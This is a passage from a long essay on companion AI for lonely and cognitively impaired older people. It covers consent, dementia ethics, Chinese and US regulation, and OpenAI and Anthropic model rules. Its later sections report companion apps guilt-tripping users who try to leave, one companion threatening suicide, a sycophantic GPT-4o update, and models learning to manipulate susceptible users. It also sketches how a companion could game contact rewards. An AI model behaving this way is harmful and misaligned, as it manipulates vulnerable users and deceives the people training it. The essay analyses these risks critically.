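Memory loss adds a further problem, because a label works only while the user remembers it. Horwitz notes that New York requires companion chatbots to identify themselves at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's entire exchange was about a thousand words, which takes perhaps five minutes to read. A three-hour interval is far too long for someone who forgets within ten minutes.

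Answering honestly whenever the user asks depends much less on memory. Wongbandue asked more than once whether Billie was real, and each question gave the chatbot a chance to correct him while he was making up his mind. It could have written, "No. I'm a computer program. There is no flat and nobody to meet." A companion AI should also say that it is a program, without being asked, if the user starts making plans that depend on its being a person, such as laying a place for it at dinner.

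Consent has a similar weakness. Under section 3 of the Act, a person who can retain information only briefly may still be able to make a decision. This rule is sensible for a choice such as whether to ring someone now. But if the 86-year-old woman agrees on Monday to weekly summaries for her daughter, they will still be arriving in November. Her consent may have been valid on Monday, but she cannot withdraw it once she has forgotten that the summaries exist.

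As with the Osaka chatbot's family news, the machine could ask the user before it shares each item: "I'd like to tell your daughter that you slept badly this week. Is that all right?" A single request is easier to understand than a general policy, and the user can refuse one item without rejecting the whole arrangement. But someone who says yes to everything may not understand what she is agreeing to. Asking her to say in her own words what her daughter will be told would be a better check than asking "Do you understand?"

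### Helping someone decide

The Act distinguishes people who can make a decision from those who cannot, but the government's *Draft MCA Code of Practice summary* also describes it as a framework for supporting people to make their own decisions. Nobody should conclude that a person cannot understand something before trying to explain it in a way that suits them, such as in simple language or with pictures.

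A companion AI could do some of this well. It can repeat an explanation as often as she needs, wait for the time of day when she is most alert, and show a photograph of her daughter next to the question. It could offer one choice at a time, since she would have to remember three options to answer "Would you like to ring your daughter, go to the choir or see what's on at the library?" But the same techniques can steer her. If the AI waits until she is in a good mood to ask about summaries, it may be choosing the moment when she is most likely to agree.

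Professionals have little official guidance on where to draw that line. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the government has not updated the main code of practice since 2007. It consulted on a new draft in 2022 but did not take it forward.

Research with cognitively impaired users has only begun. In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake and colleagues (2026) studied how acceptable older people found such a robot. In London, 17 older people living in the community tried it during focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact, had one at home for a week and then gave interviews.

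Participants in both cities saw value in the robot for lonely older people. Whether they found it acceptable depended partly on how quickly it replied, how well it timed its turns in conversation, and how much control they had over it. They noticed that conversations with it had limited depth, and raised concerns about privacy and about the robot replacing human contact. The researchers conclude that such robots may offer acceptable "low-intensity support" to some older people, including some with mild cognitive impairment, if users can adjust them.

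This is useful evidence that people with mild impairment can live with such a robot for a week and explain what they think of it. The study did not set out to test whether the robot made them less lonely. The researchers also fitted the Osaka interviews into themes drawn from the larger London group, so they may have given less weight to anything that mattered only to the people with impairment. A week is too short to learn whether users forget what they agreed to. Giving users control helps only if they remember they have it, so the robot may have to remind them how to quieten it.

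Two other small studies lasted longer. Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2026), in *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot*, followed five older patients with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. In a study summarised in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, eight people with early-stage dementia used MindTalker, a companion based on GPT-4, for about a month. They liked its novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and stressed that it could not replace human connection. Studies this small can reveal problems but cannot show how common they are.

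### Earlier wishes and a changed person

The woman could also leave her companion AI instructions while she still has capacity. At 82, she might tell it to alert her daughter if she stops eating, never to repeat what she says about her son's marriage, and not to suggest that she see people. In England and Wales, a binding advance decision can only refuse medical treatment, so if she later lost capacity, these instructions would be evidence of her wishes. Whoever decided for her would have to consider them along with her present feelings.

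Her earlier request and her present needs may conflict. Suppose that at 88, with more advanced dementia, she asks every evening why nobody comes, and brightens whenever her daughter visits. She can no longer weigh her old request for silence against her new distress. Should the companion AI still follow that request?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that a competent person's earlier decisions keep their authority. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a good meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. His example was Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He thought only the earlier Margo could judge what suited her life as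 a whole, so respecting her autonomy meant following the document. He accepted that compassion might be a reason to treat her anyway.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected that many people never form such an overall view of their lives and take things as they come. People also struggle to predict what living with dementia will be like. Someone who adapts to another illness can revise her instructions, but Margo no longer could. Dresser therefore gave priority to the patient's current interests. Some philosophers go further and ask whether a patient who has lost enough memory and character is a different person from the one who gave the instructions.

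Dworkin's argument is strongest when a person's earlier decision expressed a deep value and acting against it cannot be undone. A request to stop suggesting contact is rarely like that. If the machine offers a woman a call to her daughter and she enjoys it, little has gone wrong, and if the call upsets her, the machine can stop offering. Her present reactions should count for more than her earlier request here. Likewise, if she once asked the machine to nag her about the choir and the noise now frightens her, it should drop the subject.

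Her instruction about secrets deserves more weight, because once the machine has told her daughter what she said about the marriage, nobody can take it back, and she may no longer be able to foresee the quarrel. The same applies if, at 82, she named a man she never wanted to see again. Her cheerful agreement, at 88, to ring him is not enough to cancel that warning, because she may have forgotten her reasons for it.

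### A call to a husband who has died

A woman with cognitive decline might ask her companion AI one evening to ring her husband, who died six years ago. If the AI tells her he is dead, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, then ask again the next day. If it says he is at work, she may feel better but wait up for him.

Carers of people with dementia disagree about such comforting lies. The case for them is that her distress is real and she may not retain the correction, but she may also discover the lie or act on it. The Big sis Billie case shows how dangerous a false belief can be when it gives somebody a reason to leave the house. A human carer who says "He'll be home at six" can at least see her put on her coat at half past five, but a machine may not notice. A machine should certainly never imitate the husband's voice.

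The machine can often avoid both replies by responding to the feeling behind the request: "You're thinking about him. What would you like to tell him?" If she talks for a while and still wants company, it could offer to ring her daughter, who misses him too. If she asks directly whether he is dead, it should tell her the truth gently. Her family could agree on the wording beforehand so that the machine and her carer tell her the same thing.

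One such request is not a reason to alert anyone, since people call for the dead when half asleep or grieving. But if she was clear on Monday and is looking for her husband on Tuesday, she may have delirium, a sudden confusion that an infection or a new medicine can cause. Delirium needs prompt medical attention, so the machine should contact someone quickly, and immediately if she says she is going out to find him.

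### A call she has forgotten

A user with cognitive decline might get a half-hour call from her daughter at ten and tell her companion AI at eleven that nobody has phoned for weeks. If the AI treats this as true, it will suggest ringing her daughter, and she will gladly accept. If this happens three times a day, her daughter will receive 21 extra calls a week and may stop answering.

Software that learns from which suggestions a user accepts would make this worse. A withdrawn user who refuses calls could teach a robot to stop offering them, but a user who forgets each call accepts every suggestion, so the software learns to suggest calls more often.

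The machine can remind a user of calls she has forgotten. It might say, "Your daughter rang this morning. She told you about the garden, and she's coming on Saturday," which gives her the news again without another call. She may still feel lonely, even an hour after a long conversation, and the machine should not argue with that. It could look at photographs with her or offer to ring somebody else. Her daughter could agree on how many calls a day she is happy to take. If the mother consents, the machine could also tell her daughter that she is forgetting the calls.

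A companion AI should also remember refusals for a user who forgets them, and treat her first one as her answer for the day. If it suggests choir at nine, ten and eleven and she says no each time, each question is new to her, but anyone watching would see the AI pressing her until she agreed.

### When the only relative is the danger

This woman has a daughter who rings and visits, but another user might have only a nephew. Suppose he visits on the day her pension arrives, and she tells the companion AI, "He needs another £300. I'm not to mention it." On the LSNS-6, he counts as a relative she sees every month. An AI that encourages family contact by default would suggest inviting him more often, and if he is her emergency contact, it would send its concerns about the money to him.

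The machine should stop suggesting contact with him, but it should not secretly block her calls. She may love him, and the £300 may be a gift she can afford. The machine has only part of the story, and a false accusation could drive away the only relative she has. A sensible first step would be to ask her, when he isn't there, whether she is happy to give him the money and what would happen if she refused. If she is frightened or unsure, the machine could offer to connect her with someone outside the family, such as her bank, an advocate or the council's adult safeguarding team.

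If she has capacity and does not want help, the machine should generally respect that, although threats or immediate danger would justify an alert. If she fears her nephew, her refusal might not be voluntary. If there are serious signs that she cannot understand what is happening to her money, a trained person needs to assess the situation, and the machine should pass on what she said without declaring her nephew guilty. Before selling the device, the company would have to arrange for these reports to reach someone with the power to act.

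The nephew may also have set up the machine. If he controls the account, he could read her complaints about him, remove other people from her contacts, or tell the machine that visitors upset her. A maker can reduce this risk by requiring a second contact from outside the family, keeping her conversations private from whoever pays, and having the machine ask her before it follows a relative's instruction to keep someone away.

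## China's rules for human-like AI services

Most of the safeguards discussed so far are voluntary, but China now requires some similar ones by law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC; 国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published draft rules for human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments for four weeks. It issued the final version, the Interim Measures, with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

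The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated all 32 articles of China's rules in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. A robot like ElliQ would fall under the rules if its maker offered it in China.

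### What changed between the draft and the final text

| Subject | Draft | Final rules | Effect on pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing social interaction | Must not be a "design goal" | Must not be a "service goal" | Requires no contact suggestions |
| Harm to relationships | No services that damage social relationships | No excessive pleasing or inducing of dependence that damages real relationships | Limits how far the machine may draw users away from people |
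| Long use | After two hours, a reminder to pause | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time | Requires an unprompted message, but not about other people |
| Emergency contacts | Older users and minors must name one | Providers must ask all users for a guardian or emergency contact | Requires acting without asking in a crisis |
| Sharing conversations | Only with consent, unless another law allows it | The same | Forbids most other acting without asking |
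| Imitating relatives | Banned for older users | Banned only for minors | None |

The Measures require a companion AI to push a user toward other people only when the user shows extreme emotion, in which case it must calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If the 82-year-old woman calmly tells her AI that she has spoken to nobody all week, it may lawfully offer to ring her daughter or just suggest the crossword. Providers must also be able to give "emotional boundary guidance", which the Measures do not define. A regulator could take it to include occasional reminders that the user has friends, or only reminders that the AI is not a friend.

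The rules also mostly allow a companion AI to insist on human contact. No article specifically bars a provider from limiting a user's time with the AI until she phones someone, although a general ban on emotional manipulation might apply in bad cases. The rules on ending a conversation are clearer. When a user asks to stop, the service must do so promptly and may not keep talking to make her stay.

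The ban on harming relationships is narrower than it was in the draft. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reproduces the Chinese wording, which joins pleasing, dependence and damage to real relationships in a single clause. If a regulator has to prove all three, a company may make a user dependent as long as the user's relationships are not damaged. Someone with no relationships left would then have no protection under this clause. That fits the idea of compensation, but dependence can also hurt a person who has nobody, for example when the service closes. Some experts seem to read the ban more broadly. In *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026), the researcher Huang Wenhong describes it as covering excessive pleasing and induced dependence, without mentioning relationships.

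### Emergency contacts and imitation relatives

Under the final rules, a provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis, such as planning suicide. It must do the same if the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. The draft had a separate rule for older people, but the final rule applies at every age, which avoids treating a competent 82-year-old as vulnerable just because of her age.

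The financial rule could backfire for someone like the aunt whose nephew takes her pension. If he is her only emergency contact, the company must alert him, because the Measures make no exception for a contact who is causing the danger.

The draft's ban on imitating relatives would have stopped a company from selling an older widow a chatbot that spoke like her late husband. It might also have banned a chatbot that played an invented granddaughter, since the wording was unclear about whether the relative had to be real. The final version keeps this protection only for minors. China's Civil Code protects people's likenesses and voices, so copying a real daughter's likeness or voice without her consent may still be illegal.

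There was a good case for the ban. A son may visit less if he knows that an AI copy of him rings his parent every evening, and a woman with dementia may not realise that the caller is a copy. But a competent widow may want to hear an imitation of her husband's voice, knowing what it is, and a ban based on age would overrule her. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a critique of the final rules, argues that the criteria for vulnerable groups are too simple and should take account of a person's mental condition. Under that approach, the law could forbid imitations of relatives for people of any age who cannot keep in mind that the imitations are artificial.

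### The regulators' reasons

The five departments acknowledged that companionship for older people is a useful application, according to China Daily's *Policy Digest* (2026). Their concerns included content harmful to minors, cybersecurity threats and ethical problems. The Measures encourage companies to expand companionship for older people, so the government evidently wants to limit these products without discouraging them.

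Much of the public argument is about children. In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, an article from the overseas edition of People's Daily, 钟 (2026) describes a boy who chatted to an AI late into the night and lost interest in playing outside. 钟 worries that the boy will not learn to handle disagreement and refusal. This is less of a concern for older people, who have decades of experience with both.

Another argument applies to users of any age. *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), an essay in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), argues that messages can each be acceptable and still add up to emotional manipulation, so regulators have to look at how a product works and what it is for. For example, it is fine for a companion AI to tell a widow, "I always have time for you," but if it does so whenever she thinks of ringing her son, it is competing with him for her attention.

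### A lawful product that isolates its user

Suppose a company sells the 82-year-old woman a companion AI that follows every specific instruction in the Measures. It tells her it is an AI, reminds her of the time and stops when she says goodnight. It is also cheerful at any hour, remembers every ache and never brings up another person, and after a year she has stopped ringing her daughter.

The company wanted her to renew her subscription and did not care whose time the product took. The Measures do not settle whether replacing her daughter was a "service goal". It was not if a goal must be something the company set out to achieve, but it may have been if a goal can also be a result that the company knew about and chose to keep. The change from "design goal" to "service goal" might help a regulator, because it suggests that how a company runs the product after launch also counts.

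The best evidence would be a decision in which the company had to choose between users' contact with other people and their use of the product. For example, it might test a version that asks after users' families, find that people phone relatives more and use the machine 10% less, and drop the version for that reason. The test report would show that the company knew the product's effect and preferred the extra use. Staff targets and whatever the company rewarded when it trained the model could also be evidence. Advertising might be even more direct. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), says that makers of companion robots should not promise to "replace family affection" or "cure loneliness". He also recommends that they keep records of their ethics reviews, which a regulator could compare with what they later sold.

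A company could avoid leaving such evidence by never asking whether its users still see other people. The draft would have made this harder by requiring companies' safety assessments to cover how they complied with most of the rules, including the ban on making replacement a goal. The final list of assessment topics covers hours of use, users' ages, crisis handling and protections for older people, but does not mention that ban or contact with other people. Provincial regulators review the assessments every year and can inspect companies on site, so they will learn how long people use a service, but may not learn whether those people still have contact with anyone else.

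The ban on excessive pleasing does not depend on a goal, so it may be easier to enforce, but someone still has to decide how much pleasing is excessive. In 法治日报's *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), Ma Yufei argues that the effect of emotional replies depends on their strength, frequency and timing, so a regulator cannot judge them one at a time. Technical standards would have to define the ban in terms that testers can measure. Testers could, for instance, play a user who mentions a friend's invitation in fifty separate conversations, and count how often the AI encourages her to go, changes the subject or gives her a reason to stay in. This test would detect an AI that talks people out of seeing friends, but not the one in the example, which never mentions friends.

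Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The limit rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Even that is less than $30,000, which a big company would hardly notice. Regulators can also order the company to stop the service, which would cost it far more.

### New York and California

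New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires disclosure at the start of a conversation and every three hours. It also requires companies to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so penalties for two days could exceed the largest fine in the Chinese Measures.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The law requires break reminders every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. An early version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction.

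As enacted, these two laws require companies that serve adults to disclose that their product is an AI and to refer users in crisis to help. Neither has special rules for older or cognitively impaired people. The product that leads the 82-year-old woman to stop ringing her daughter would be legal in both states if the company met those two requirements. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the two laws with the Chinese draft and concludes that the American approach leaves the relationship to the user and intervenes only over suicide or self-harm. China's Measures, by contrast, forbid companies to damage a user's relationships, but they do not require companies to support them.

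The American approach has an advantage for a competent adult, since no official has to decide whether she is too attached to a machine. Its weakness is that it treats a company's influence on her as part of her own choice. A ban on companies deliberately replacing her friends or trying to make her need the machine does not overrule anything she wants, because she can still talk to it all day.

### The cost to users

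The Chinese rules interfere with private life mainly through the checks they require. 钟 found that some companion apps, including EVE and MoMood, now make adults enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number before they can start. An 88-year-old who has outlived her family and friends may have no number to enter. If the app refuses her, the rule excludes the kind of person for whom a companion AI is least likely to replace human contact. Providers could accept a social worker or a local official as the emergency contact instead.

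Companies must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence, which is difficult without analysing what users say. The draft explicitly required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence. The final text leaves that sentence out, but companies may still use software to assess how attached users are to their companion AI, based on what they confide in it.

Some users lost their companions altogether. The operators of Doubao and Qwen, two of China's biggest chatbots, announced that they would withdraw custom characters on the day the rules took effect. Doubao's operator called this a product adjustment, but Quartz (2026) reports that the new rules forced it. Most companionship users in the Guangzhou survey used Doubao, though the survey does not show how many had a custom character. A rule meant to prevent dependence may have caused those who did to lose their companions suddenly,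 which is more painful for users who are already dependent.

Doubao's ordinary chatbot is still available, and people can confide in it too. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, 张 (2026) doubts whether regulators can separate companion services from general ones, since a general chatbot can also create dependence. A strict rule for companions may therefore push lonely users toward general chatbots whose makers have thought less about loneliness.

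Cui Jingzi suggests a less intrusive approach in 法治日报's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026). Companies would have to provide separate controls for the functions that most affect emotional attachment, so that users could decide how deep the relationship becomes. The 82-year-old woman could let the machine remember her medicines but not the private things she tells it, or she could leave everything as it is.

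### Whether reminders work

There seems to be no published study of whether two- or three-hour reminders change how people use a companion AI. Many older users would never receive one. The ElliQ owner who spent 60 to 90 minutes a day with her robot, for example, would not reach two hours. How often reminders appear also depends on what counts as continuous use. If ten short chats over a morning count, a talking robot could remind its owner about the time throughout the day.

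People also get used to warnings. In brain-imaging research on computer security messages, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found in 2015 that the brain's visual response to a warning dropped sharply by the second time people saw it. The drop was smaller when the warning changed its appearance. A spoken warning may be harder to ignore than one on a screen, but it will probably also lose its effect if it is repeated every evening.

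A reminder may not change anything when people notice it, either. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted by 钟, says that as conversations go on, children may care less whether they are talking to a machine than about getting a response. The same could be true of a widow who has known for years that her companion is a program. Yao also argues that showing pop-ups does not prove a platform has done its duty, because the rest of the design may still encourage people to keep talking.

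A reminder about the time could hurt someone who is talking about her husband's death, because it could feel like the rejection that some of Shi and colleagues' participants described. The final rules allow the AI to give the reminder in conversation, so it could wait for a pause and say, "We've been talking for two hours. Would you like to go on?"

Because the reminder is compulsory in China, researchers could not compare users who get it with users who don't, but they could compare different wordings. Half the users might hear only how long they had been talking, while the other half also heard that a daughter had called at four. If the second group returned more calls but stopped talking no sooner, mentioning the daughter would be doing more good than reporting the length of the conversation.

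## How OpenAI and Anthropic write and train such a goal

A company that wants to obey such laws, or to treat its users well, has to get a language model to behave accordingly. Many companion products run on a larger developer's model. For example, MindTalker, the companion for people with early-stage dementia, used OpenAI's GPT-4. The larger developer's rules and training therefore affect how a companion talks to an older person even before the companion's maker writes any instructions.

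### What the two developers have written

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Root-level rules apply to everyone, including companies that build products on the model, while many others are defaults that a company or user can change.

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". The model must support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the model as a companion. It may not enter any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".

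In the rule's examples, when a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight, the approved reply offers to talk and asks what would help most, without mentioning other people. When a user is thinking of dropping all their friends, the approved reply suggests telling the friends how the user feels or talking to someone else the user trusts. The same version also forbids the model from acting without asking. It can help a user work out how to approach someone, but it must never message that person on its own initiative.

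None of these examples involves a mentally competent woman of 82 who likes her quiet weeks and has asked the model to stop making suggestions. Because the section is root-level, she cannot turn off the requirement that the model support her connection to the world. But OpenAI describes root-level rules as mostly prohibitions, so the model could probably meet this requirement by not competing with her daughter and placing a call whenever she asks.

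OpenAI has since revised the Spec, adding principles for users under 18 in December 2025. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a text reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the reorganised text similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

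The new text is more explicit about paternalism. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it may not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A companion could therefore ask the 82-year-old woman once whether she might miss the choir, but it could not keep suggesting the choir based on its prediction that she will eventually agree.

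Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. To illustrate reflection, OpenAI describes a user who might regret sending an angry email. Most people would welcome a warning before sending one, but a contented recluse may not want to be warned about her solitude.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also adds a subsection on how earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. If the woman said in January that she enjoys the quiet, the model could hold back a suggestion in March, though her remark may no longer be a good guide if her sister died in February.

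In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that relies more on explaining reasons than on fixed rules. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but it should also show that it cares whether the person has other good sources of support. The constitution treats fostering isolation as corrosive and paternalism as disrespectful.

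Anthropic also lets users tell Claude to stop recommending professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. A request to stop suggesting phone calls is similar and arguably less risky, so Claude should presumably honour it.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Outsiders can check whether a reply breaks a rule more easily than whether it falls short of good character. But a model with good character might respond better in a situation nobody wrote a rule for, such as when a user's friends have all died.

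Both companies reject engagement as a goal in itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Session logs don't show which time is non-beneficial, because they look the same whether an hour of conversation was the best part of an isolated woman's day or the reason she did not ring her sister. The commitment covers only OpenAI's own training, so another company could build a companion on the model and still pay its product team for longer sessions.

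OpenAI goes further for users under 18, committing in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources. Extending that rule to people over 80 as another vulnerable group would treat competent adults like minors.

### OpenAI's work on emotional reliance in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI reported on its first large effort to train a model to address what it calls "emotional reliance". Search Engine Journal explains the term as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. This is broader than emotional dependence as the Guangzhou survey measured it, because it includes replacing real-world support.

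OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It trained GPT-5 to recognise such attachment in conversations and encourage contact with other people. In one published example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them but explains that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it.

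OpenAI then tested the model on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance. An automated grader judged 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 50% for the previous version. The company reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies across the sensitive topics it worked on, according to Search Engine Journal.

These results show that training can change what a model writes, but they are weaker evidence that the replies were right. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a score of 97% means that the model closely matches one version of a standard that experts dispute. The test also did not measure whether users went on to see other people more often. A reply that suits someone with an unhealthy attachment could annoy a widow who has made a light remark about her neighbours.

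OpenAI promised in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests should help OpenAI notice if a later model encourages more reliance, but they won't protect against a model that sends people away too readily unless they also penalise that.

### From a written rule to a trained reply

Developers usually turn a rule into behaviour in several steps. An example of such a rule is "Offer to arrange contact if the user gives an opening, and accept a refusal."

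1. **Example conversations.** Staff or a language model write situations in which the rule matters, such as the 82-year-old woman saying on Friday that she has spoken to nobody all week. They add good replies, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. **Graders.** People, or another model that has the rule in front of it, judge new replies. A grader might reject a reply that repeats an offer the woman has already turned down.
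3. **Preference data.** Graders compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

A common formula connects the choices in the third step to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

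probability that a grader prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a grader prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the graders' choices. The scores reflect only what graders preferred, so if graders like replies that sound caring, those replies will score higher.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

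training score = r(reply) − β × log(new probability of the reply ÷ original probability)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. This limits how far it can exploit mistakes in the reward but does not correct them.

In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in 2024, a model learns to reason about the written rules before it answers, and a grader given the rules supplies the reward. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies using written principles, then compares pairs of replies to produce preference data. Anthropic says Claude now uses the constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible replies.

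OpenAI and Anthropic have not published all the details of how they train their models. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and does not explain in it how particular behaviours are trained. An outsider can read the rule about real-world ties but cannot tell how many training conversations dealt with it, or whether any of them involved older users.

OpenAI also explains why its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the opposite, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, if graders approve whenever a model responds to the word "lonely" by mentioning friends, the model could learn that association instead of the reason for mentioning friends. It might then suggest that a woman call a friend whose funeral she has just attended.

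### Three rewards and three candidate replies

All the methods described so far reward replies that look good to a grader. A company could instead reward what happens after the reply, but it would have to choose which outcomes to count.

Here are three ways a companion might answer the woman on Friday evening. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Minutes of conversation that follow | Contact suggestions | Chance that she talks to someone the next day |
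|---|---|---|---|
| Clinging: "Stay a bit longer. I've saved a story for you, and nobody listens like you do." | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| Nagging: "Ring your daughter. Or your son. And there's choir tomorrow!" | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Offering: "A whole week is a long time. How has it been? I can ring your daughter if you like." | 12 | 1 | 35% |

A reward for session length ranks the clinging reply first, the offer second and the nagging reply last. A reward for the number of suggestions to contact people reverses that order. Only a reward for human contact the next day ranks the offer first, followed by the nagging reply and then the clinging one.

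Combining the rewards does not avoid the choice. Suppose the company adds the minutes of conversation to w times the chance of contact, where w is the number of minutes it considers one day with human contact to be worth. The offer beats clinging only if

12 + 0.35w > 40 + 0.20w

which means that w must be more than about 187. The company would have to value a single day with human contact above three hours of use. A team that thought it was being generous by setting w at 60 would still train the machine to cling.

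### How a model could game each reward

The danger of rewarding session length is real. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that the makers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Researchers working with the companion app Chai reported in 2023 that choosing replies with a model trained to predict engagement made conversations up to 70% longer. Knox and colleagues suggest that such objectives may also help produce companions that act anxious or jealous, though their paper proposes possible causes without testing them.

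Clinging is easiest to see when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to users' farewells from six companion apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies, ranging from 13.5% to 59% by app, used tactics such as guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or pretending to hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to support well-being, used none. In experiments with adults from the general population, manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment.

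In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) says the audit covered five major platforms, apparently leaving out Flourish, and that all five used the tactics. He argues that an app which acts hurt makes leaving doubly hard, because the user loses a source of comfort and also seems to be abandoning someone who needs her. He suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, since they have fewer others to look after. That is plausible, but the audit did not test it. If he is right, a companion could replace the people an older woman cares for as well as those who care for her.

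Longer relationships show similar patterns. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample was small and recruited largely online, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is, and a companion robot for an older person is a different product. But the robot's maker could reward the same behaviour without explicitly asking for it.

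A reward for suggesting contact has a different flaw, because the machine can raise its score just by making more suggestions. It could suggest the daughter, the son and the choir all at once, then repeat them at breakfast. Graders asked to reward "encouraging human connection" would cause a milder version of this problem if they gave credit for every mention of a friend. The woman may then stop telling the machine when she has had a quiet week, to avoid the suggestions.

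Rewarding later human contact is closer to what the designer wants, but someone has to check that it happened. If the AI asks, "Did you ring your daughter?", a user may say yes to please it or to stop it asking. An AI trained on her answers could learn to ask in whatever way makes a yes most likely. Phone records would expose invented calls, but a ten-second call to a wrong number could still earn the reward. The AI could also earn it by being so dull or cold that she rings somebody to escape it.

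The companion AI could also get credit for calls that would have happened anyway. If a user rings her son every Sunday at six, a suggestion to call him at five to six will appear to have prompted the call.

There is evidence that models find such shortcuts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the most susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. A companion trained on user ratings might therefore be clingy with the few people who reward clinginess, and a good average score would hide this.

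### Learning when to suggest contact

A better approach is to measure how much difference a suggestion makes by choosing at random when the companion makes one. Health researchers call this a micro-randomised trial because it randomises moments rather than people. Using it to train a companion's contact suggestions is only a proposal.

Once a day, the machine would check whether the woman is available, meaning that she is awake, has no visitor and has agreed to receive suggestions. If she is, a virtual coin toss decides whether it suggests contact or says nothing about it. Researchers then record whether she talks to another person for at least five minutes during the next 24 hours. Let

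- I = 1 if she is available and 0 if not
- A = 1 if the machine makes a suggestion and 0 if it does not
- Y = 1 if she has contact within a day and 0 if not
- S = the circumstances, such as the time of day or whether her daughter rang yesterday

The effect of a suggestion in circumstances s is

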